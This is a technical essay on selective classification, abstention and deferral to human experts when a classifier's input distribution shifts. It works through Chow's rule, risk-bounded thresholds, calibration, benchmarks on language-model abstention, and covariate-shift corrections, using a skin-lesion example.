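# Abstaining and deferring to humans when a classifier's inputs change

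## What abstaining and deferring are meant to achieve

A classifier is a program that gives each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Selective classification is a way of building a classifier that can abstain, meaning that it gives no prediction on some inputs. The method doesn't specify what happens to those inputs next. Learning to defer is a way of building a classifier that can pass an input to a particular decision-maker, usually a person, whose answer is final. Older work calls both "rejection". Engineers have studied both options since the 1950s, when the task was reading badly printed characters. More recently, the two methods have drawn interest as safeguards against distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

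*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists changing inputs as one of five practical research problems about accidents with machine learning. It considers a model that is trained on one distribution and used on another, with plenty of labelled data from the first and little or none from the second. The paper sets two aims for such a model. It should often perform well on the new data, and it should output a signal that goes along with its errors, such as a low confidence score, so that it can take a cautious action or ask a human when it is performing badly. Even when the new data are too unusual for accurate predictions, the model can meet the second aim by reporting a high expected error rate.

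They worry about confident errors. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. Some of the authors had seen this in their own systems. A diagnostic classifier could give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. A program managing a power grid could wrongly but confidently conclude that a region is short of power, and overload the grid. Automatic safety checks that depend on a learned component, such as a vision system that reports whether a route is clear, have the same weakness. Nearly a decade later, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) still listed errors in clinical systems and inappropriate output from language models among the results of distribution shift.

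Asking a human is the natural response, but Amodei and colleagues raise two worries about it. If the output has many parts, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask. The first worry mostly goes away for a classifier, since the question is always which label is right. The second remains, and it is a reason to distinguish abstaining from deferring. A system can abstain and use a cautious default when no human is available, but it can defer only if someone is there to answer.

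### Three ways the data can change

The data have a joint distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and their correct labels y. It is the product of P(x), the mix of inputs, and P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. Distribution shift is any change in P(x, y) between training and use. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes, and they require very different things of a system that abstains.

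Suppose a classifier sorts magnified photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, including melanoma and nevus (an ordinary mole). It was trained on photographs from a clinic whose patients mostly have light skin, and a second clinic, whose patients mostly have darker skin, starts to use it. The mix of photographs has changed. If any given photograph is as likely to show a melanoma as before, this is covariate shift, meaning that P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The right answers are the same, but the classifier had few examples of darker skin to learn them from. *The Impact of Multidisciplinary Research on Progress in Skin Cancer Prevention* reports that models trained mostly on light skin misclassify more lesions on darker skin.

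P(y | x) may not stay the same, however. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that where the labels come from biopsies, the disease causes the appearance of the lesion and not the other way round. So if melanoma is rarer at the second clinic, an identical photograph is now less likely to show one, and P(y | x) has changed too. A change of equipment can also alter P(y | x). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences between scanners as a common source of covariate shift. But Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe an imaginary sepsis predictor for which new monitoring equipment changes the relation between readings and disease, so the standard correction for covariate shift does not help. They think that combined shifts are more common than not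 in healthcare. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable, because checking it would require the missing labels.

Now suppose the photographs stay the same, but the second clinic's pathologists draw the line between an odd-looking mole and an early melanoma in a different place. The same photograph can then have a different correct label. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, and it is called concept shift in the general literature. Butler and colleagues cite the redefinition of sepsis as a real example. The definition moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, which changed which patients count as having sepsis.

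Abstention does not help with a pure shift of this kind. A confidence score depends only on the input, so if the mix of inputs is unchanged, the scores are too. The classifier abstains on the same cases as before while its error rate rises. The remedy has to come from outside the classifier, and Castro and colleagues suggest recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them.

The third possibility is a lesion of a ninth kind. This is a new-class input, one whose true class was absent from training, so every label the classifier can give is wrong. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of the 8,238 test images in the public ISIC 2019 skin lesion benchmark belong to an "unknown" category that never appears in the training set. A classifier that always picks one of the eight diagnoses therefore gets at least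 24.8 percent of the test images wrong. Outside benchmarks, the new class may not have a name yet. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals had recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

Researchers use "label shift" to mean different things. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) call inputs from new classes "label-shifted", while Butler and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in how common each disease is.

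Liang and colleagues argue that a system should abstain where it is likely to be wrong, whatever the reason. This goal doesn't quite match either of the two kinds of rejection that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates. "Novelty rejection" turns away unfamiliar inputs, and "ambiguity rejection" turns away inputs whose label is uncertain even with ample training data. A perfect novelty detector would accept familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong and reject photographs of darker skin that the classifier gets right. Liang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody before them had explicitly treated abstaining on errors caused by covariate shift. A year later, *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still described covariate shift as underexplored in this setting.

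### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g equals 1 on inputs where the system answers and 0 where it abstains. In practice, g nearly always compares a confidence score with a threshold. The score is usually the probability that the network assigns to its top label.

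Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers:

φ = E[g(x)]

Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

Here E is the average over the data, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. On a finite sample, plain averages take the place of the expectations. Here are ten invented predictions from the skin-lesion classifier, in order of confidence:

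| Lesion | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right |
| 2 | 0.97 | right |
| 3 | 0.95 | right |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.91 | right |
| 6 | 0.86 | right |
| 7 | 0.78 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.70 | right |
| 9 | 0.62 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong |

With no abstention, coverage is 1 and the error rate is 4/10. With a threshold of 0.8, the system answers on lesions 1 to 6, so coverage is 6/10 and selective risk is (1/10) / (6/10) = 1/6, or about 0.17. Raising the threshold to 0.9 drops lesion 6, which was right, so coverage falls to 0.5 and selective risk rises to 1/5. The remaining error is lesion 4, a confident error of the sort Amodei and colleagues describe. Only a threshold above 0.93 removes it, and then the system answers on three lesions out of ten.

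Coverage and selective risk both depend on the data distribution. For shifted data, Liang and colleagues keep the same formulas but take the averages over the data the system receives in use. A hospital can measure coverage from the first day because it requires only inputs, but measuring selective risk requires correct labels, which are scarce or missing in a new setting. An operator may therefore know that the classifier still answers on 60 percent of cases without knowing how many of those answers are right.

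### Chow's rule

The classical rule for setting the threshold goes back to C. K. Chow. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading degraded print as a problem in decision theory, assigning a loss to each outcome and finding the system with the lowest expected loss. In 1970, Chow analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the rule in its modern form. If a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of c, the system should answer only when the most probable label has probability at least 1 − c.

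The derivation takes two lines. For a given input x:

Expected cost of the best answer = 1 − max P(y | x), and cost of abstaining = c.

Answering is no worse when 1 − max P(y | x) ≤ c, that is, when max P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c.

Choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each input also gives the lowest average loss. With c = 0.1, an error is as bad as ten abstentions and the threshold is 0.9. If a lesion's top label has probability 0.93, the expected loss from answering is 0.07, which is below the 0.1 loss from abstaining, so the system answers. At 0.86, the expected loss from answering is 0.14, so the system abstains. Charoenphakdee and colleagues restrict c to values below 0.5, which suits the aim of avoiding harmful mistakes because the system then abstains whenever it has less than an even chance of being right.

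All this assumes that the confidences are the true probabilities. If those in the table are, the expected cost over the ten lesions is 1.74 for answering every time, 1.00 for abstaining every time and 0.75 for Chow's rule. On the actual outcomes in the table, however, the rule makes one error and abstains five times, for a total cost of 1.5, which is more than the 1.00 for abstaining every time. Ten cases are too few to show whether the confidences are at fault, because even perfectly accurate ones would produce at least one error among the five most confident answers about 23 percent of the time. Finding out requires testing calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, on many more cases.

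Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, looked at what happens when the probabilities are only estimates. In their example with two classes, the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. No single threshold gives the best decisions, but using a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second does. They tried separate thresholds on optical and radar remote-sensing images of English farmland, with five classes of ground such as carrots and bare soil, and found higher accuracy than with Chow's single threshold at reject rates up to 20 percent. However, they set the thresholds on the same test data that they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust, so the theoretical point is better supported than the experimental result. Chow's rule can also tolerate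 some errors in the estimates because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe, it needs only the top label and which side of 1 − c its probability falls on. With c = 0.2, mistaking 0.88 for 0.96 doesn't change the decision, since both are above 0.8.

Each kind of distribution shift undermines the assumption differently. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same, so the ideal rule makes the same decision on every photograph as before, but the classifier's estimate of P(y | x) goes wrong in regions where training data were sparse. If the relation between picture and diagnosis has changed, the classifier applies the rule to outdated probabilities. The problem is starkest with new-class inputs, because a typical neural network outputs scores that sum to 1 over the labels it has. It can therefore give melanoma a score of 0.95 when the lesion is of a ninth kind and the true probability of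 each of the eight labels is zero.

The cost c can also be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a cost to disengaging an autopilot. They prefer to set a tolerable selective risk and search for a threshold that keeps the risk within that limit with high probability, provided that new data are like the old.

### When somebody has to take the case

Chow's c is one number for every abstention. That makes sense if the cost is a delay, or the fee for a test that always gives the right answer. It fits badly when the case goes to an expert, meaning the human or other outside decision-maker who receives it, because experts make mistakes and make more of them on some cases than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built learning to defer on this difference. Let s be 1 when the system passes a case on and 0 when it answers. The cost of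 one case under rejection and under deferral is then:

Rejection: (1 − s) · (model's loss) + s · c

Deferral: (1 − s) · (model's loss) + s · (expert's loss)

They prove that the two problems are equivalent if the expert's loss is the same on every case, as it is for an infallible expert, and the penalty for passing is set to match. Otherwise the best decision depends on both the model and the expert. In their illustration, a model learns that it is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment and passes them to a doctor. But suppose the doctor is even worse at them, and is right 60 percent of the time where the model is right 70 percent of the time. Chow's rule with c = 0.1 sends every such lesion to the doctor, which raises the chance of error from 0.3 to 0.4. Conversely, a doctor who can order further tests may be worth consulting even when the model is fairly confident. The rule for a fallible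 expert therefore has to compare the model's chance of error with the expert's on each case.

Work on selective classification often doesn't clearly distinguish abstaining from deferring. Liang and colleagues, for example, motivate abstention by suggesting that doctors could take over the uncertain cases, but coverage and selective risk don't measure anything the doctors then do. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) does distinguish them, stating that selective classification assumes no downstream expert.

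In the ten-lesion example with the threshold at 0.8, the clinic could send a doctor the four lesions that the system withholds. Selective risk is 1/6 however well the doctor does, but the clinic's total errors depend on the doctor. The clinic makes one error in ten if the doctor gets all four right and five if the doctor gets all four wrong, which is one more than the classifier would have made alone.

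## Setting a confidence threshold and testing it on changed data

### The 2017 algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv turned their preference for a tolerable selective risk into an algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk. The operator supplies a trained classifier, a target error rate such as 2 percent, and a failure probability δ such as 0.001. The algorithm returns a threshold and an upper bound on selective risk, and the chance that the bound is too low is less than δ. It works as follows:

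1. Take m labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training, and rank them by confidence score. The score is the largest softmax output, softmax being the function that turns a network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1.
2. Put the threshold in the middle of the ranking, so that the system accepts the more confident half, and count the errors in that half.
3. From the number of accepted examples and the number of errors, compute an upper bound b on the true error rate.
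4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise raise it. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes log₂ m steps, rounded up.

The third step is needed because a lucky sample can contain few errors. The bound is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would not yet be extremely unlikely. With n accepted examples, e errors and k search steps, b solves:

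Σ (j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / k

The left side is the exact binomial probability of e errors or fewer when the true error rate is b. Dividing δ by k corrects for looking at the same data repeatedly. If each step has a chance of at most δ/k of producing a bound that is too low, the chance that any of the k steps does so is at most δ.

Suppose there are 5,000 held-out examples, which means 13 search steps, and δ is 0.001. At one step the system accepts 1,000 examples and gets them all right. Only the j = 0 term remains:

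(1 − b)^1000 = 0.001 / 13 ≈ 0.000077, so b ≈ 0.0094

A perfect record on 1,000 examples therefore guarantees only that the error rate is below about 0.94 percent. On 100 examples it would guarantee 9.0 percent. The search adds little to the bound, since a single step at δ = 0.001 would give 0.69 percent. The proof has a small gap, because it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance, although the search picks each one based on the earlier results. Dividing δ by the number of possible thresholds, 5,000, would close the gap and raise the bound to about 1.5 percent.

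Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right on 93.54 percent of them. They set thresholds on about 5,000 images and measured the results on another 5,000:

| Target error | Coverage | Selective risk | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 2.98% |
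| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% | 3.99% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% | 6.00% |

Their best-known result is for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, where an answer counts as right if the true label is among the network's top five predictions. With a target error rate of 2 percent, the system answered on 59.4 percent of the test images and got 1.89 percent of those wrong.

However, the reported bounds are tighter than the formula allows. For the 1 percent target on CIFAR-10, the system accepted about 3,911 of the threshold-setting images and made 31 errors. The formula then gives a bound of about 1.5 percent, not the reported 0.99 percent. The ImageNet guarantee should be about 2.3 percent. These corrections don't change the measured error rates.

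These networks are now outdated, but the algorithm works with any classifier and any confidence score. A poor score reduces coverage, but the guarantee still holds. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote that the hardest open question was how to train the classifier and the acceptance rule together. In 2019 they proposed SelectiveNet, a network that learns both together.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof treats the accepted held-out examples as independent draws from P, the old distribution, restricted to inputs that pass the threshold. The binomial formula bounds the error rate on that restricted distribution. The proof then equates this error rate with the selective risk in use, which requires new inputs to come from P as well. If they do not, the bound still holds for P but does not limit the errors that the operator will see.

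Suppose the skin-lesion classifier answers on 800 of 1,000 photographs and makes 8 errors. The clinic then starts accepting photographs from patients' phones, and these make up a fifth of the total. The classifier answers on 70 percent of the phone photographs and gets half of those answers wrong. On the familiar photographs, it answers as often and as accurately as before.

| Per 1,000 photographs | Answers | Errors |
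|---|---|---|
| Before: 1,000 familiar | 800 | 8 |
| After: 800 familiar | 640 | 6.4 |
| After: 200 from phones | 140 | 70 |
| After: total | 780 | 76.4 |

Coverage falls from 80 to 78 percent, while selective risk rises from 1 to 9.8 percent. A clinic that watches only coverage would not notice the problem, because a two-point change between batches of 1,000 is ordinary sampling variation. If the 200 new photographs showed a ninth kind of lesion instead, all 140 answers would be wrong, and selective risk would be 18.8 percent with coverage still at 78 percent.

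Raising the threshold could fix the clinic's system only if its wrong answers on phone photographs have lower confidence than its right ones. The order in which the score ranks inputs therefore matters as much as the threshold.

### Ranking and calibration

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a score falls short of a perfect ranking, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy without abstention is a, a perfect ranking has this accuracy at coverage c:

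1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

The selective-classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. In the earlier table of ten lesions, a is 0.6. At a coverage of 0.6, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 5/6, so the gap is about 0.17. At a coverage of 0.8, the system accepts all six right answers and two wrong ones, which is the best possible result, so the gap is zero.

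Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- Label noise, from inputs whose correct label is uncertain even with perfect knowledge of P(y | x).
- Approximation error, from a model too simple to capture the relation between input and label.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. If q(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer on x is right, this term is the average of q over the inputs that an ideal ranking would accept, minus its average over the inputs that the system does accept.
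- Sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples.
- A remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift.

The terms overlap, as they acknowledge. A larger model usually reduces both approximation and ranking error, and shift can worsen the ranking directly.

Their appendix gives results for two sizes of Gemma 3, a Google language model, on multiple-choice questions. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gap on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the quarter with the noisiest labels. Part of that difference arises because a model that gets nearly everything right has few errors to rank wrongly.

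Better calibration does not necessarily narrow the gap. Suppose the lesion classifier is overconfident, and each confidence is replaced by its square. Scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 become 0.98, 0.94 and 0.90, but the order of the lesions stays the same. At 60 percent coverage the system accepts the same six lesions as before and makes the same error. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this holds for any recalibration that preserves order. Recalibration still matters to an operator who fixes the threshold in advance, as Chow's rule requires. With the threshold kept at 0.8, the system now accepts five lesions instead of six, but this only moves it to another point on the same trade-off between coverage and risk.

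The most common recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax. This preserves the order of inputs by confidence when there are two classes, but may not when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one input has raw outputs (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so their order reverses. They argue that such swaps need finely tuned outputs, but this argument is weak because two inputs change places if their confidences cross anywhere between 1 and T. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can reorder inputs freely, narrowed the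 gap most.

The tests also covered shifted data. CIFAR-10C adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severities. Camelyon17 contains tissue images, some with tumour, and its test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Accuracy fell further below the ideal as the shift grew. These comparisons hold coverage fixed, which favours the classifier, because coverage can also change when an operator keeps the old threshold.

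### Satellite images and video

The largest of the 2026 tests used satellite and aerial photographs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers for four datasets on top of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They corrupted the test images with synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, at five severities. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clean images to 34 percent at the third level of cloud and 15 percent at the fifth.

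One test of abstention was to drop the least confident 10 percent of predictions and measure how much accuracy improved on the rest. The gain shrank towards zero as the changes to the data became more severe. For a few encoders it turned slightly negative, meaning the remaining predictions were less accurate than the full set. Some of this decline was unavoidable, because the largest possible gain shrinks as accuracy falls. Even with a perfect confidence ranking, dropping 10 percent of predictions can add at most 9.3 points at 84 percent accuracy and 1.7 points at 15 percent.

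The gap averaged over all coverage levels is more informative. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. A random ranking would give about 0.15 at 84 percent accuracy, 0.37 at 34 percent and 0.28 at 15 percent. These benchmarks are rough because the published figures are averages over encoders and datasets. Confidence still seems to have separated some right answers from wrong ones under cloud, though much less well than on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention cannot remove confident errors, which is fair for the small amount of abstention they tried. An operator would have to abstain on most images to get a tolerable error rate, and would need labels from cloudy images to know how many.

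Temperature scaling did not even improve calibration here. For encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under the third level of cloud was 0.403 with temperature scaling fitted on clean images and 0.400 without it.

The ranking degrades less under mild shift. Light motion blur left it almost as useful as on clean data, with an average gap of 0.045 at the lowest severity, close to the clean figure. The gap reached 0.148 at the highest severity.

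Abstaining still helped in a second case, video question answering. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short clips and had it state its confidence. The model saw up to 18 frames of each clip in one condition and 6 in the other.

| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
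|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no confidence threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at threshold 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at threshold 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

When frames were missing, the error rate at the old threshold stayed the same and coverage fell. An operator would hope for this result, but each condition had fewer than 200 accepted answers, so the error rates are uncertain by several percentage points.

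When the model lost two thirds of its frames, accuracy fell by 3.8 points and mean stated confidence by 2.8, so the two moved roughly together. Ortiz nevertheless regards the result as a failure because median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, but confidence should follow accuracy rather than the number of frames. A variant of the experiment supports Ortiz's concern better. It used a different prompt and took the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer as the confidence score. When the model saw only the first half of each clip, accuracy dropped from 82.4 to 77.3 percent, but average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

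### Language models and unanswerable questions

A language model can abstain in words, without a confidence threshold. The hardest test is a question with no right answer, such as a request for a drug dose that depends on the patient's weight when the weight isn't given. Any definite answer is wrong, as it is for an input from a new class, but the question may still resemble the training data.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets, containing more than 35,000 such questions in total, and tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. They made some of the questions by deleting the information needed to solve ordinary mathematics and science problems. They counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as abstention, for example one that pointed out what was missing. A smaller language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88 percent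 of the time. Larger Llama models abstained hardly any better than small ones.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the models they were built from. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of the two reason for longer, it solved more answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or declined. The written reasoning often contained doubts, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones and still fail to abstain. A prompt describing when not to answer did increase abstention in *AbstentionBench*.

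Newer models show the same pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that take both images and text on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with a picture. The models abstained 41.3 percent of the time when an instruction referred to an object that was not in the picture, and 2.6 percent of the time when it could refer to several objects. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 made it abstain less. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) also found that open reasoning models were worse at abstaining than ordinary versions of the same models.

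A likely cause is the reward. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess costs nothing. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of c, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. Answering then pays only when the chance of being right is above c, which is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − c. Maximising the average reward directly proved fragile. In a maze task with a safe exit, the program almost never took the exit at c = 0.1 and always took it at c = 0.3 or more. They therefore maximise a different quantity:

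(1 − c) · log P(right) + c · log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithms keep the training signal strong when right answers become rare, so the model doesn't get stuck abstaining on everything.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting, c = 0.8, cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent of all problems, while right answers fell by only 3.1 points. These problems all have answers, so they test whether the model abstains when a problem is too hard for it. Selective risk remained high. The model answered at most 20.9 percent of problems correctly before the change, and so at most 17.8 percent afterwards, so about a third or more of the answers it still gave were wrong. If the model's confidence matched its accuracy, at most a fifth would be wrong at c = 0.8.

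## Repairing abstention for data unlike the training set

How an operator can respond to a failing threshold depends on the available data. With only the trained model, the operator can use a different confidence score. With unlabelled inputs from the new setting, the operator can correct for a change in the mix of cases, or look for inputs on which the training data don't settle the answer. With a few hundred labels from the new setting, the operator can reset the threshold.

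### A better score from the same model

Liang and colleagues replace the largest softmax output with a score based on the raw outputs that the softmax receives. Let z₁ be the largest raw output and z₂ the next largest. They propose two scores:

Confidence margin = z₁ − z₂

Geometric margin = d₁ − d₂

The geometric margin uses each class's raw output divided by the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer. This division turns the raw outputs into distances in the network's internal space, and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest distances.

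Multiplying all raw outputs by a constant never changes the order of the margins. The two inputs whose confidence ranking reversed under temperature scaling, (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3), have confidence margins of 1 and 0.1, so the first ranks higher at every temperature. Liang and colleagues also expect the highest raw outputs for an input from a new class to be close together, which makes the margin small. But if the network gives one class a much higher raw output than the rest for a ninth kind of lesion, the margin is as misleading as the softmax.

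Their main test used EVA, an image classifier that is right on 88.8 percent of ImageNet. They mixed the 50,000 ordinary test images with versions corrupted in 19 ways, with 17,256 photographs from new classes, or with both. The table gives selective risk in percent, averaged over the lowest tenth of coverage levels and over all of them:

| Test images | Softmax, coverage up to 10% | Margin, coverage up to 10% | Softmax, all coverage | Margin, all coverage |
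|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 3.20 | 0.16 | 3.38 | 2.39 |
| With corrupted | 4.52 | 0.24 | 5.93 | 4.77 |
| With new classes | 13.1 | 1.04 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| With both | 5.21 | 0.34 | 6.56 | 5.43 |

The margin helps most when the system answers only its most confident cases, as a cautious operator would want. But the gain over all coverage levels is about one point with or without shift, so the margin seems to fix a poor ranking that this network already had before the shift. On two other tests with shifted data, the margin made little difference. Average risk was 10.0 percent against 10.1 for animal photographs that included new locations, and 14.2 against 14.0 for Amazon reviews that included new users. Liang and colleagues compared only rankings and left the choice of threshold to later work.

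### Adding distance from the training data

An operator who also has labelled training examples can check where the classifier went wrong on them. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh treat abstention as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. Let p_right(x) be the density of inputs that it gets right, and p_wrong(x) the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on such tests, the best score is the likelihood ratio:

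s(x) = p_right(x) / p_wrong(x)

Among all rules that reject a given share of correct answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. The ratio ranks inputs the same way as the true probability of being correct, so the ideal ranking is the same as in Chow's rule. The largest softmax output gives this ranking if it is calibrated. The confidence margin does too if, in addition, nearly all the probability is on the top two classes.

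The new part is a way to estimate the ratio without relying on calibration. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the method measures distances between these lists. Let uᵢ be the distance from a new input to its i-th nearest neighbour among the training examples that the classifier got right, and vᵢ the same for those it got wrong. The score averages over the k nearest neighbours, with k between 25 and 50 working well:

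Distance score = (1/k) · Σ log(vᵢ / uᵢ)

An input that is twice as far from the errors as from the successes scores log 2, or about 0.69. A second version fits bell-shaped distributions to the successes and errors and compares distances to their centres. Either can be added to the margin or the softmax score, with a weight λ that keeps the two parts similar in size:

Combined score = distance score + λ · output score

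The next table shows selective risk in percent, averaged over all coverage levels. CLIP is a model that matches images with text. The image tests include sketches and corrupted photographs.

| Test | Largest softmax | Margin | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, seven image sets | 8.43 | 5.67 | 5.01 |
| EVA, four image sets | 5.43 | 4.11 | 3.86 |
| Amazon reviews, shifted | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

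Most of the gain on images comes from the margin, and distance adds a little more. The best combination was different each time, so choosing it after the fact slightly overstates how well the method works. The method needs few labels. On ordinary ImageNet, the CLIP combination matched the margin alone with about one training image per class and beat it with 1 percent of the labels.

The theory applies to shifted data only if p_right and p_wrong describe the inputs the system receives in use, but the method estimates them from training examples. If the network places a ninth kind of lesion among ordinary moles that it classifies correctly, the distance score will be high even though the answer is wrong.

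### Reweighting the held-out examples

Unlabelled inputs from the new setting show how the mix has changed. Under covariate shift this is enough to correct the old estimate of selective risk, because the old labels remain valid. Each held-out example gets a weight equal to its frequency in the new mix Q divided by its frequency in the old mix P:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Estimated selective risk = Σ w · (errors among answers) / Σ w · (answers)

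An operator can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then raise the threshold until the weighted risk is tolerable.

Suppose 20 of the skin clinic's 1,000 held-out photographs came from phones, and phones now supply half of the cases. A phone photograph gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.02 = 25, and any other a weight of 0.5 / 0.98 = 0.51. With the same answer and error rates as in the earlier phone example:

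| Held-out photographs | Answers | Errors | Weighted answers | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 familiar | 784 | 8 | 400 | 4 |
| 20 from phones | 14 | 7 | 350 | 175 |
| Total | 798 | 15 | 750 | 179 |

Without weights the selective risk is 1.9 percent, and with them it is 24 percent. The correction reveals the problem without a single new label, but almost everything now depends on 14 answers. A standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

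(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (20 · 25² + 980 · 0.51²) ≈ 78

So 1,000 examples are only about as useful as 78, and even that figure overstates how much they help when the aim is a guarantee. If the classifier had answered all 20 phone photographs correctly, the binomial formula with δ = 0.001 would still give an upper bound of 29 percent on the error rate for phones, or about 15 errors per 100 cases overall.

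If the held-out set had contained no phone photographs, P(x) would be zero for them and their weights would be undefined. The weighted estimate would then describe only the familiar half of the cases. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, note that guarantees for covariate shift often assume that every kind of new input could also have occurred in the old data. Reweighting also fails if the relation between photograph and diagnosis has changed, because it then relies on outdated labels.

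### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues drop the assumption about overlap. In their method, PQ learning, the learner gets n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, and Q can be anything. The learner chooses from a fixed class of rules, each of which assigns one of two labels to every input. It abstains where rules that agree on the training data disagree on the new data. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

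1. Choose a rule h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Find another rule that agrees with h on all the training data and disagrees with it on as many as possible of the new inputs that the system still accepts.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, abstain wherever they disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

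Suppose the rules are cut-offs on a lesion's diameter, every harmless mole in the training data is under 5 mm, and every melanoma is over 8 mm. Any cut-off between 5 and 8 mm fits the data. The system abstains in that gap if many of the new lesions fall there, but if hardly any do, it answers everywhere, since few errors are possible.

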